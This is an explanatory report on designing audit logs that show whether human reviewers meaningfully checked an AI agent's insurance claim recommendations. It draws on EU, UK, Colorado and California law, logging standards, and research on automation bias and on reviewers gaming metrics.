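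Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for some contracts, laws and cases of explicit consent. The article does not require a log of the reviewer's conduct, but the GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate compliance, so an insurer that relies on human involvement must be able to show that it took place.

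Under guidelines that European data-protection authorities revised in 2018, human review must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Under the same guidelines, organisations should record the degree of human involvement, and the stage at which it occurs, in their data protection impact assessment. That assessment describes the process as a whole, so it can't show what happened in an individual decision.

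Two court rulings show what kind of evidence can matter. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose score had contributed to a bank refusing a loan. The bank had made the final decision, but the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. Showing such a pattern takes records of many applications, and SCHUFA could get the lenders' decisions only from the lenders. Like an override rate, the pattern can't show whether lenders were right to follow the score, but the court's test concerned only how much they relied on it.

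The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in April 2023 on drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court found that Uber had not shown that the staff's involvement was more than symbolic. A record of what the staff read and whether they could have decided otherwise would have been directly relevant.

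In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the domestic version of Article 22. Under the new provisions, in force since February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. The provisions don't require a log of the review either. In the ICO's example of the manager who only glances at red-rated candidates, the employer would need evidence of what the manager considered for each of them, because an average across all candidates would hide the cursory review of that group.

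Both the EU and the UK restrict solely automated decisions more tightly when they are based on health data. If Reviewer 14's approval counted as a token gesture, the insurer's refusal could itself be unlawful, rather than only lacking a safeguard.

### California

California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027, but they apply to fewer systems. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that the technology must replace or substantially replace human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output without human involvement. Involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The technology trade group CCIA (2026) had complained that Colorado's threshold was much lower and asked the state to tighten it.

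The same log entry can therefore help a business in one state and hurt it in the other. Suppose a hiring manager opens an AI score at 10:31 and studies it alongside the candidate's work samples. In California, examining the score counts toward the human involvement that puts the system outside the rules. In Colorado, seeing the score triggers the presumption, and the employer needs the record of the work samples to rebut it. California's rules do not cover insurance, so they would not apply to reviewer 14's claim.

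People affected by a covered decision in California can ask for the system's specific output and how the business used it. The business would find it difficult to answer without a stored copy of the output linked to the decision.

### From legal test to log field

In this table, "required" means the law or draft itself calls for the record. "Supporting" means the field would help prove something the business may need to show.

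| Legal test | Log fields | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado: the decision-maker saw the output before or during the decision | Times at which the recommendation appeared and the reviewer decided | Supporting |
| Colorado: the output limited what the decision-maker saw or could choose | Option set, cut-offs, sorting rules and cases screened out | Supporting |
| Colorado: independent review of substantial other information | Documents and pages opened, in order; prior judgement; reason for the decision | Supporting |
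| Colorado: time reasonably necessary | Active review time, length of documents, workload and time targets | Supporting |
| Colorado: authority and expertise | Outcomes the reviewer could choose alone, second approvals needed, training | Supporting |
| Colorado: decision inconsistent with the output | Exact recommendation, linked to the final decision | Supporting |
| Colorado: human review on request | Reviewer's identity, authority and training; timestamps; evidence available; access to system information; result and written justification | Required in the August draft |
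| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26: system logs | Automatically recorded events, kept for at least six months | Required for high-risk systems once the postponed duties apply |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26: human oversight | Training, power to override, documents opened, results of seeded cases | Supporting |
| GDPR, Article 22, and UK law: more than token involvement | Documents opened, active review time, power to change the outcome | Supporting |
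| SCHUFA ruling: the decision draws strongly on a score | Share of decisions that follow the score, at each score level | Supporting |
| California: human involvement | Training in interpreting the output; output and other information viewed; power to change the decision | Supporting |
| California: access to information about the decision | Exact output and how the business used it | Needed to answer a request |

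## Building the decision record

An insurer that wants evidence for these legal tests has to choose its log fields before anyone complains, because it can't recover a screen layout or an unlogged click months later. The simplest method is to list what an auditor will ask and work backwards:

| An auditor's question | What the software has to log |
|---|---|
| Who decided, when and with what authority? | Reviewer, time, decision, outcomes the reviewer could choose alone |
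| What did the AI work from? | Model and prompt versions, pages sent to the model |
| What did the reviewer see? | Exact text, layout, screen size |
| What else could she have chosen? | Options on the screen and in menus, any default, effort for each |
| What did she think beforehand? | Prior judgement, or a note that nobody asked for one |
| What did she do with the evidence? | Pages displayed, clicks, scrolls and window focus, with times |
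| What were her working conditions? | Claims waiting, time targets |
| Was the decision right? | Any complaint, appeal or second decision, linked to this one |

The line "refusal approved by reviewer 14 at 10:32" answers only the first question, and leaves out the reviewer's authority. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives a more basic list of six fields that a log needs under the EU AI Act: the AI system, the time, a reference to the input, the output, the operator and any risk flags. The insurer's line has only the time and the operator. Adding the other four would show what the AI recommended, but not whether reviewer 14 opened the medical report.

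*Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) proposes software that chooses, from the options a company's policies allow, how to carry out a request. For each choice, it saves a "decision artifact" that lists the options, the reason for rejecting each unsuccessful one and the final selection. In September 2026, Chernov ran a small test, without human reviewers, to compare which questions could be answered from this record and from an ordinary admission log, which comes from a checker that accepts or rejects a single proposal. The test covered ten decisions that applied automated rules about what may run on a company's servers.

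An auditor could answer all six of Chernov's audit questions from the artefact but only two from the admission log. Both records showed whether the system had admitted the request and why it had rejected an option. Only the artefact showed which option the system had used, what else it had considered and whether a permitted alternative existed. It also held enough information for an auditor to work out the choice again.

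Chernov designed both the artefact and the questions. An admission checker never receives any alternatives to report. The prototype's artefacts also lacked some of the contents in Chernov's own definition, including the circumstances of the decision. They still scored six out of six because no question covered those circumstances.

Chernov's sixth question, whether an auditor can recalculate the choice, has no equivalent in human review. Brain API picks the highest-ranked option that passes the policies, and applying this rule to the ten artefacts reproduced all ten choices. Reviewer 14 followed no written rule, so an auditor could not recalculate her decision even from a perfect record.

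Chernov also found that the first version of Brain API's rule format could express only 3 of 49 policies that other people had written, while an extended version could express 28. Chernov notes that testing the design only on its author's own scenarios would have left the defects in place. The insurer should likewise test its log design by taking 20 old complaints, building trial records of similar cases, and asking someone outside the project to answer the complaints from those records.

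### Raw events and derived measures

A raw event is something a program recorded at a particular time, such as a page appearing or a click. A derived measure, such as active review time, is calculated from raw events. The insurer should store the two separately so that the raw events stay unchanged when a measure's definition changes.

Reviewer 14's active time of 41 seconds counts only the claim page. The application form, which was also part of the review, was on her screen for another 9 seconds. If the insurer redefines active time to include every document in the file, hers becomes 50 seconds. With the raw events, it can recalculate active time for all its past decisions. If it had kept only "active time: 41 seconds", it would have to compare old and new decisions under different definitions, and its reviewers would all seem to slow down on the day of the change.

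The record should store each derived value with the version of its formula and the date of the calculation. When a new value is calculated, the record should also keep the old one, so that an investigator who reported 41 seconds in March can still show where the number came from. "Evidence consulted: yes" is also a derived value, although many systems would store it as a fact.

Raw events also depend on the logger's settings. If the software logs at most one scroll every five seconds to save space, a careful reader and a hasty one may have the same number of recorded scrolls. The record should include the version of those settings.

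### From the AI's output to a later correction

Several programs handle a claim, and each can log only what passes through it:

| Stage | Events | Component that writes them |
|---|---|---|
| AI analysis | Pages sent to the model, versions, full reply | Gateway between the agent and the model |
| Preparing the screen | Recommendation, option set, layout version | Claims server |
| Display and review | Page appeared, focus, blur, scroll, click | Review page in the browser |
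| Opening documents | Document version and pages delivered | Document store |
| Decision | Choice, reason, reviewer's authority | Claims server |
| Carrying it out | Letter or payment | Correspondence or payment system |
| Correction | Complaint, new decision, reason for any change | Complaints system |

All the components send their events to a logging service, which can add entries but not change or delete them. A gateway can log the requests that pass through it but not planning or tool use inside the agent's own software, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article for a company that sells a gateway. The program that runs the agent has to log the planning and tool use.

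Neither the agent nor the reviewer should be able to edit the log. If the agent wrote "I checked all six documents," the entry would only repeat its claim, while the gateway can log which pages the model received. A reviewer facing a complaint has a reason to add a document she never opened. Even an honest reviewer who corrected the log from memory would replace an observation with a recollection. Her account still belongs in the record, but as a separate entry under her name, such as "I read the report on paper."

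Having two components log the same step also helps reveal errors. If the document store delivered the medical report but the browser never displayed it, the software probably loaded it in advance. If the browser logged a page that the store never delivered, one of the logs is wrong.

Corrections should also be new entries. Suppose the claimant complains on day 19. A second reviewer reads the medical report and asks a specialist about it, and the insurer pays the claim on day 41. The refusal from day 1 stays in the log, and the payment becomes a new entry that refers to it. Chernov's design treats revised decisions the same way.

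The new entry should give the reason for the change. Here the deciding evidence was in the file on day 1. If the claimant had sent a new scan with her complaint, the payment would not show that reviewer 14 had missed anything. The complaints system also has to use the same decision number as the claims server, or somebody will have to match their records by name and date. Many refusals are never challenged, and for these the outcome field should read "no complaint" rather than "correct", because the refusal may still have been wrong.

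### Saving what the reviewer saw

The insurer can save an image of the page when it appears or reconstruct the page later. Reconstruction requires the exact text, the screen size, the browser version and the version of the template (the file that sets the layout). Storing these details takes much less space than storing an image, but the reconstruction can be wrong without anyone noticing. Suppose template 12 displayed refusals in a red banner and template 13 replaced the banner with a plain sentence. If reviewer 14 saw the banner but the record lacks the template version, an investigator may rebuild the page with template 13 and conclude that the reviewer saw a mild recommendation.

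A snapshot of the visible screen omits anything further down the page, while a snapshot of the whole page includes text that the reviewer may never have reached. Auditors need the scroll events to tell which parts the reviewer could see.

An insurer that prefers reconstruction can test it by rebuilding 300 pages and comparing them with snapshots. If all 300 match, the true share of mismatches is probably below 1% (about 3 / 300). The insurer should repeat the test after major software changes.

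In addition to the saved summary, the record needs the model's version, because a supplier may update a model without changing its name. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises data about what software does, has separate fields for the model that a program requested and the model that answered. The prompt, which contains the agent's instructions, needs a version number too. For example, a new instruction to keep summaries under 200 words could explain why the agent began to leave out medical findings. Driouich and colleagues treat missing links between logs and system versions as a separate gap, because without them nobody can reproduce the system's behaviour.

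### Clocks and missing events

Small clock errors can reverse the recorded order of events. Suppose the server logs that the recommendation appeared at 10:31:00, and reviewer 14 opens the application form at 10:31:40. If her computer's clock is 45 seconds slow, the computer logs the opening at 10:30:55. She then seems to have looked at the evidence before seeing the recommendation, which would wrongly count in her favour.

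The software can measure the difference by sending a message to the server and back:

offset = ½ × [(t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₄)]

The computer sends a message at t₁ and receives the reply at t₄, both by its own clock. The server receives the message at t₂ and replies at t₃, by the server's clock. The offset, which is how far the server's clock is ahead of the computer's, is ½ × [(t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₄)]. If t₁ is 0 seconds, t₂ and t₃ are both 45.1 and t₄ is 0.2, the offset is ½ × (45.1 + 44.9) = 45 seconds. The Network Time Protocol, the usual system for setting computer clocks, uses this formula, which assumes that the message and the reply take equally long to arrive. The record should contain the original time and the offset, not just a corrected time, so that others can check the correction.

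Events can also disappear, for instance when a connection fails. If each component numbers its events, a jump from 5 to 8 means two are missing. The browser can also send a short signal every ten seconds to show that logging still works, and report the total number of events when the reviewer decides. If anything is missing, the logging service flags the record as incomplete.

These checks help explain the 29 seconds that reviewer 14 spent away from the claim page. She spent 9 of them on the application form. During the other 20, the signals continued and no numbers were missing, so the logging worked and she was probably using a program outside the claims software. If the signals had stopped, the entry for those 20 seconds would have to be "unknown". Fields need separate values for "no", "unknown" and "not asked", because a blank could mean any of the three.

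### What a hash chain can reveal

An append-only log still has an administrator who may be able to change it. A hash chain makes such changes visible. A hash is a short code that a formula computes from some data, and in a chain each entry's hash also depends on the one before:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash and H is the formula. A toy version can multiply the previous hash by 3, add the number in the new entry and keep the remainder after division by 97. The chain starts from 0:

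| Entry | Calculation | Hash | Hash if someone changes 9 to 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary displayed, 180 words | 3 × 0 + 180 = 180 | 83 | 83 |
| Application form on screen, 9 seconds | 3 × 83 + 9 = 258 | 64 | 84 |
| Refusal approved after 70 seconds | 3 × 64 + 70 = 262 | 68 | 31 |

Changing 9 seconds to 29 would make it look as if reviewer 14 had studied the form the whole time she was away from the claim page. But it would also change the last hash from 68 to 31. In this toy version, a different entry would often produce the same hash by chance. Real systems use formulas such as SHA-256, which cover every character of an entry, and nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same hash.

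An administrator who can rewrite the whole log can recalculate all the hashes after the change, and the chain will look intact. Deleting the last entry also leaves a valid chain of two. The insurer therefore has to deposit the latest hash somewhere it doesn't control, for example with its auditor every evening. The auditor would then notice that the log ends in 31 or 64 instead of the deposited 68. Changes made before that evening's deposit would go unnoticed.

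According to its own press release, the VeritasChain Standards Organization combines these techniques in a framework called VAP. It uses SHA-256 chains, digital signatures to identify who issued each entry, and deposits in outside logs. The framework also addresses the conflict between a log that nobody can alter and a person's right to have data deleted. A system can encrypt personal details and later destroy the key, which makes the details unreadable but leaves the chain intact.

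A hash chain protects a false entry as well as it protects a true one. If faulty software logs 29 seconds when the form was open for 9, the chain preserves the 29. It also can't reveal an event that no component logged. To find such errors, the insurer can have a tester perform scripted actions, such as opening page 2 of a medical report for exactly 20 seconds, and then check the log against the script.

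### The completed record

With all of this in place, the record of reviewer 14's decision might look like this. The last four rows are derived measures.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Decision number | 2071-1 |
| Reviewer and authority | Reviewer 14; may refuse, pay or refer alone; needs team leader to ask for evidence |
| Agent, model and prompt | Agent 3.2; supplier's exact model version; prompt 17 |
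| Pages sent to the model | All pages of all six documents |
| Recommendation | "The claim clearly fails; refuse", with the 180-word summary in full |
| Documents the AI cited | Application form, policy, employer's statement |
| Screen | Template 12, 1920 × 1080 pixels, snapshot saved |
| Options on the first screen | "Approve refusal", "other" |
| Options under "other" | Pay, ask for evidence, refer to a specialist; menu not opened |
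| Default | None |
| Effort | Approve: 1 click, 3 seconds. Ask for evidence: 4 clicks, 50 words, about 4 minutes |
| Prior judgement | Not asked |
| Recommendation appeared | 10:31:00 |
| Claim page | Scrolls at 10:31:03 and 10:31:09; out of focus from 10:31:34 to 10:32:03 |
| Application form | Page 1 of 4, from 10:31:40 to 10:31:49 |
| Medical report and four other documents | Links worked; not opened |
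| Time outside the claims software | 20 seconds |
| Earlier visits, printing, reported work away from the screen | None |
| Same report opened for an earlier claim | No |
| Working conditions | 40 claims waiting; no time target |
| Decision | Refusal approved at 10:32:10; no reason required |
| Missing events | None detected |
| Outcome | Complaint on day 19; paid on day 41; deciding evidence in the file on day 1 |
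| Active review time, 60-second idle limit | 41 seconds (claim page only); 50 seconds (with documents) |
| Framing | Directive force 3 out of 3; sounds 95% sure |
| Overstatement | 53 points for medical claims with this wording |
| Evidence coverage | Reviewer 8%; AI's citations 42% |

An auditor can use this record to answer seven of the eight audit questions, but not what reviewer 14 thought beforehand, because nobody asked her. From the one-line approval alone, she could have read the medical report carefully. The full record makes that very unlikely, because she didn't open the report for this claim or an earlier one, and there is no sign that she printed it. She may still have read the whole summary.

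The record also shows that the insurer's agent received the medical report but didn't cite it in its summary. The first screen offered one outcome, and requesting the evidence that might have changed the decision took about 80 times as long as approving.

### PROV, OpenTelemetry and ISO/IEC 24970

No published technical standard covers all these fields. PROV, which the web standards body W3C has recommended since 2013, is a general format for describing where something came from. It distinguishes entities (such as a document), activities (such as a review) and agents (people, organisations or software responsible for an activity). In PROV, reviewer 14 (an agent) carried out the review (an activity), which used the summary and generated the refusal (both entities).

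This works well for connecting the refusal to the model version and the documents behind it. But PROV's relation "used" is too coarse for human review, because it could describe either a page that was open for 9 seconds or a report that somebody read twice. PROV also has no standard terms for an option set, a default or the effort required to reject a recommendation. The insurer could define its own terms for these, but another organisation's software would not interpret them automatically.

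OpenTelemetry is closer to the insurer's daily needs, but its conventions for generative AI are unfinished. The project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026. According to Wang, they still had "Development" status and no official release on 21 August. They cover model calls, an agent's planning and tool use, and the results of automated or other evaluations. Wang's overview includes no event for a person opening a document or approving a recommendation.

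The conventions also make capturing the text of prompts and answers optional, because that text often contains sensitive data. An insurer that keeps the default could have a record of the summary's token count and how long it took to produce, but not the summary itself. The insurer should also note which version of the conventions it uses, since field names may change before the first release.

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026), an untested design proposal, points out that ordinary traces of an agent's calls may not show whose delegated authority the agent acted under. If the claims agent passes the medical file to a second agent for summarising, the record should identify both agents and link the second agent's work to the original task.

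ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard in preparation, deals specifically with logging in AI systems. It sets requirements and provides an information model for logging events, and organisations are meant to use it with a risk management system (StandICT.eu, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*). *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported on 5 June that the standard had reached the final-draft stage. *Artificial intelligence*, an undated project page from the German standards body DIN, calls it ISO/IEC 24970:2026 but lists the European version as a final draft. The international version may be out, but the page doesn't confirm it.

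A European draft builds on it to support the EU AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) was open for comment in May and covers events that help organisations spot hazards, monitor a system and notice substantial changes. In line with the Act, its only heading about the people who review results is in the part on remote biometric identification. An insurer that followed the draft would probably have a good log of its agent, but would have to design most of the log of reviewer 14's conduct on its own.

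For now, the insurer could use OpenTelemetry's names for the agent's work and its own names for human review, with PROV-style links between the two. It should give its auditors definitions of its own fields, because "document opened" is of little use to an auditor who doesn't know whether viewing a thumbnail counts.

### How much detail to keep

Storage is rarely a good reason to keep only one line. These estimates assume 100,000 claims a year and leave out the claim documents, which the insurer has to store anyway:

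| What the insurer keeps | Size per claim | Size per year |
|---|---|---|
| One-line approval | 100 bytes | 10 MB |
| Text, options, versions and events | 30 KB | 3 GB |
| The same with a screen image | 430 KB | 43 GB |
| The same with a five-minute screen recording | 25 MB | 2.5 TB |

Even with images, a year of records would fit on a cheap USB stick. Screen recordings take nearly 60 times as much space and could capture a reviewer's private messages, so the insurer should reserve them for short studies with the reviewers' consent. Building the system, protecting the data and paying people to examine it would cost more than storage.

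Logging can also slow the software down. Suppose a review produces 60 events and saving each one takes 0.05 seconds. If the screen waits for every event, each claim takes 3 seconds longer, or 83 hours a year in total. The browser can instead collect events in the background and send them in groups. It then needs to wait only twice, once to save the page before the reviewer can decide and once to save the decision. The two waits take 0.1 seconds per claim, or less than 3 hours a year. These figures are illustrations, and the insurer would have to measure its own system. Chernov acknowledges that Brain API's extra layer adds delay but did not measure how much.

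How much detail to record depends on how much harm a wrong decision could do and how easily the insurer could reverse it. Correcting the spelling of a claimant's name needs little more than the old text, the new text and the name of the person who changed it, while refusing disability benefits justifies the full record. The insurer should not keep less detail when the AI sounds confident, because its confident refusals of medical claims were wrong more often than right.

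The insurer can't base the level of logging on the final decision, since it doesn't know the decision when the review begins. It can log every medical claim in full and later delete the screen images for paid claims, once any legal retention period has passed. It should keep the images for a random sample of paid claims so that it can compare them with the refusals. It should also keep the basic events for every claim. Driouich and colleagues count logging only a sample as a compliance gap, and a claimant whose case fell outside the sample would have only the one-line approval as a record.

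The insurer also has to decide what happens when logging fails. If events are missing from the record of a refusal, the software can hold the refusal letter until the events arrive or another reviewer has looked at the claim. It can let a payment go ahead and flag the record as incomplete, because a claimant who is owed money shouldn't have to wait for a log.

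## How reviewers respond to being logged

Once reviewers know that the log counts active seconds and opened documents, they can produce both without reading a claim. Economists call this Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Reviewer 14 could have clicked through all six documents in ten seconds. If the insurer counted every document that appeared on her screen, her evidence coverage would rise from 8% to 100%, but she still wouldn't know how long the claimant can sit.

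### Meeting a target without a better review

The insurer can make each kind of gaming harder, but every countermeasure has a weakness:

| Target | How people can meet it | Countermeasure | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long review time | Leave the page open and scroll now and then | Compare the time with the pages displayed, and set no minimum | A reviewer can also turn pages without reading them |
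| Documents opened | Click through the file | Log the seconds on each page and, for a few random claims, ask what a document said | The questions take time and partly test memory |
| A quota of overrides | Reject recommendations where the change does little harm | Have experienced staff decide a sample of overrides and approvals again | It is expensive, so the sample will be small |
| A written reason | Paste a stock sentence, or have a chatbot write one | Compare reasons with each other, the summary and the file | Similar claims deserve similar reasons, and a chatbot can vary the wording |
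| A prior judgement | Guess what the AI will recommend | Check what the reviewer opened first | An expert may need only one page |
| Mild wording from the AI | Make the agent write "leans towards refusal" every time | Check that stronger wording still goes with higher accuracy | It takes many claims with known answers |
| Several options on the screen | Add options that nobody would choose | Check which options staff choose without the AI | A rarely chosen option may matter to a few claimants |

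The last two targets tempt the supplier and the insurer's own designers, not the reviewer.

An override quota may do more harm than a time target. Suppose the AI is wrong on 10 of 100 claims and a reviewer catches two of the mistakes, so her override rate is 2%. If her manager wants 5%, she can get there by overriding three correct recommendations to pay and asking those claimants to confirm their addresses first. Those three people then wait longer for their money, and the other eight mistakes still get through.

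Seeded cases are harder to game because the reviewer has to find specific information. She can open five more documents in seconds, but to find the doctor's remark about sitting she has to read for several minutes or choose a good search, and either would be a real review. Since she can't tell which claims are tests, the surest way to pass is to review every claim properly.

Reviewers can still warn each other about a test, or recognise one by an odd policy number. A manager who wants good results can choose easy cases. The insurer should therefore have someone outside the department write the tests, and should retire each test after a few uses. This makes the tests more expensive.

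### When an evaluator can see reliance on the AI

Reviewers may change their behaviour even without a quota. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 American freelancers through the job platform Upwork to name the objects in 50 blurred pictures. They gave an answer, saw an AI's suggestion and could then switch to it. The workers knew that the AI was right 85% of the time. A personnel specialist would score them, and a better score improved their chance of a second job at double the pay. The specialist would see every worker's final accuracy and, for two-thirds of them, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

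| | Reliance hidden | Reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all pictures | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched, when the AI disagreed | 64% | 56% |
| Final answers correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers whose reliance was visible also spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, an only weakly significant difference, but those answers were no more accurate. The workers also didn't get better at choosing which advice to reject. When Almog simulated overriding a random 14% of the suggestions that the other group had accepted, the accuracy gain from using the AI fell from 23.8 to 20.4 percentage points, close to the actual gain of 20.3 points for workers with visible reliance. An auditor who saw only the log would have credited these workers with slightly longer reviews and more overrides, although their work was worse.

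Almog explains this with a threshold. A worker who cares only about accuracy switches when her confidence in her own answer is below the AI's chance of being right, κ. If she expects a penalty for relying on the AI, the threshold becomes

τ = κ − λ

where λ is the expected penalty, measured in units of accuracy. With κ at 0.85 and λ at 0.10, a worker who is 80% sure of her answer keeps it, although the AI is more likely to be right.

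The workers had reason to expect a penalty. Almog later asked some of them to rate other workers' profiles and based their pay on how accurate a worker they rated highly later was. The raters still marked workers down for using the AI, and three extra switches lowered a rating slightly more than one wrong answer did.

Being observed can reduce people's use of AI even when no money is at stake. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) told half of the 220 participants in an online experiment that a researcher would briefly review their AI use in a video call. The review could not affect their pay, but they used the AI 4.5 percentage points less than the other half and were 2.7 points less accurate. The effect was stronger among minority participants, a difference that did not appear in the larger Upwork experiment.

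These results don't show that visible reliance would harm the insurer's claimants. No Upwork worker was as accurate alone as the AI, so most overrides were mistakes. The insurer's agent was wrong on most of the medical claims where its recommendations sounded confident, so an extra override on those claims is much more likely to correct an error. The workers also had no documents to open, and the specialist did not see their review times.

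### Accountability for accuracy, speed and method

Making people answer for their work can reduce automation errors, depending on what they have to answer for. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Students flew a simulated aircraft with an automated aid that sometimes missed a problem or gave a wrong instruction. Different groups expected to have to justify their overall performance, their accuracy, their response times or how well they kept a target centred, while a control group had nothing to justify. Students who had to answer for overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors.

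The errors were common to begin with. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students each dealt with 100 events in a simulation of the same kind. Some students had an aid, which failed to announce six of the events. They missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without the aid missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students followed an average of 3.92 of them, though they knew that the gauges contradicting the aid were always right. Students with the aid still performed better overall.

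Pressing a button when a gauge turns red has little in common with reading a medical report, and results from students may not hold for professionals. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reports that imposing accountability on airline pilots had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis. Careful pilots may also be more likely to feel accountable in the first place.

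A general reminder of responsibility may do little to make reviewers check AI recommendations. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, had people choose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard and measured checking by time, clicks and pages visited. People checked more when warned that the system could make errors, but not when told that they were responsible for the decision. Those who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, which supports logging this activity, though the link could weaken if an employer ranked its staff by clicks.

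Psychologists also separate accountability for process (how people reached a decision) from accountability for outcome (whether it was right). Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's 1999 review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, concluded that accountability makes people think more carefully when they know about it in advance, don't know what their audience wants to hear, and expect questions about their method. People who know what the audience wants tend to shift their views towards it. In a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand people, however, forecasters who answered for their results were more accurate than those who answered for their method, although accountability for method helped people share useful knowledge. Forecasters who answered for both were also more accurate than those who answered for method alone.

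This is a reason for the insurer to combine test results with an occasional conversation about how a reviewer handled a randomly chosen claim. The auditor shouldn't reveal beforehand whether she thinks the AI was right. Under a quota of overrides, by contrast, reviewers know in advance which answer management prefers.

The audit can also change which mistakes people make. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares tennis officials' calls before and after players could have them checked by Hawk-Eye, a camera system. Overturning a mistaken "out" call is awkward because the umpire must decide whether to replay the interrupted point. After review was introduced, officials wrongly called "in" 8.6 percentage points more often on balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line. They wrongly called "out" 4.1 points less often on balls that landed just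 inside it. Overall accuracy did not detectably worsen. Tournaments did not adopt the system at random, so other changes may have contributed.

Claims reviewers could shift in a similar way if the insurer investigated only complaints. Wrongful refusals lead to complaints and wrongful payments rarely do, so a reviewer worried about being investigated would start paying doubtful claims. Auditing both payments and refusals removes that incentive.

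Researchers are still gathering evidence on accountability for an AI's mistakes. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, a registered experiment due to run until December 2027, varies whether people who forecast product demand have to answer for their AI tool's errors.

### Surveillance, blame and lawsuits

A log that records how many seconds a reviewer spends on each form also shows when she goes to the toilet. Staff may reasonably object to this even if nobody ever misuses the log.

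The log can also shift blame onto the reviewer. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2016) argues that the nearest human operator can take the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the technology the way a car's crumple zone protects the driver. A log with a hundred events about reviewer 14 and none about the people who designed her screen makes this more likely. Even an honest warning can be used against her. *The Accountability Transfer Problem* (2026), a blog post on tianpan.co, notes that displaying the AI's uncertainty creates evidence of what the approver knew when she approved.

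The best reply to this objection is to log the employer's conduct in as much detail as the reviewer's. Each screen template, prompt and time target should carry the name of the manager who approved it and the date. The log should also show workload next to review time. If the insurer allowed three hours for the forty claims, each got four and a half minutes, about half the time needed to read the summary and the medical report. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* likewise recommends that organisations test whether a task leaves room for scrutiny under time pressure. These figures won't always help the reviewer, since a 41-second review is also well short of the four and a half minutes allowed.

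Fear of lawsuits pushes reviewers towards agreeing with the AI. If reviewer 14 overrides a refusal and the claim turns out to be fraudulent, the log shows that she ignored a warning, but she can blame somebody else if she follows bad advice. This fear makes λ negative in Almog's formula. If λ is −0.10 and the AI is right 85% of the time, the threshold for overriding it is 0.95, so a reviewer who is 90% sure of her own answer still defers to the AI. Consistent with this, Almog and colleagues cite research by Albright which found that lenient recommendations changed judges' bail decisions even when the information about risk stayed the same, perhaps because the recommendations protected the judges from blame.

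The insurer can't remove this risk, since a court may order it to hand over the records. Refusing to log overrides wouldn't help much, because without records the insurer may be unable to show that its reviewers did anything. The insurer can make overrides less conspicuous by also asking reviewers to give reasons for approvals and auditing both, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends. A reviewer who wrote "the medical report contradicts the summary, page 3" is also easier to defend than one who gave no reason.

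### Privacy and labour law

A log of a reviewer's conduct is evidence about the claim, but under the GDPR it is also her personal data, so the insurer needs a legal basis for processing it. Consent is seldom valid, because an employee can't easily refuse her employer. The insurer must tell reviewers what it records, collect no more than it needs and delete the data when it no longer needs them. Systematic monitoring will often require a data protection impact assessment. The GDPR also restricts reuse for incompatible purposes, so the insurer can't simply turn a log for auditing claims into a productivity score. UK law has much the same rules.

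The French data-protection authority, CNIL, fined a property company €40,000 in December 2024 over software that counted several minutes without typing or mouse movement as inactivity and took regular screenshots of employees' computers. The company could deduct unexplained inactivity from pay. CNIL pointed out that people also work in meetings and on the phone, so the software did not measure working time reliably. An insurer that docked pay for gaps in active review time would make the same mistake.

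A German insurer would need its works council's agreement before switching on such a log, because works councils have a say over technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. US law generally leaves employers freer, though New York requires them to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring. Analysing the log with AI can also bring duties under the EU AI Act, which classes AI that evaluates workers' performance as high-risk. Those duties now start in December 2027.

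The claimant has rights in the log too. In *Pankki S*, a case about a Finnish bank, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that people can learn when and why an organisation's staff consulted their data. They can't learn which employees did so unless they need the names to exercise their rights. The insurer should therefore be able to produce a version of the record that doesn't identify reviewer 14.

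### Who can see the record, and for how long

Almog's experiment suggests that a promise to ignore the data is not enough. The workers knew that the specialist had instructions to judge expected accuracy alone, and they still cut back on the AI once she could see their reliance. Telling some of them that she had been assured of their good track record made no difference. Managers who decide on pay and promotion should therefore not have the individual records at all:

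| Person | Access |
|---|---|
| Reviewer | Her own records, with the right to add a comment |
| Team leader | Monthly figures for groups of at least ten reviewers, with their workload |
| Auditor | Full records for complaints and a random sample |
| Personnel department | A written finding in serious cases, after the reviewer has replied |
| Claimant | The recommendation, the reasons and the dates on which staff used her file |

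The log should also record each time anyone opens a reviewer's record, or a curious manager could look up one person every week.

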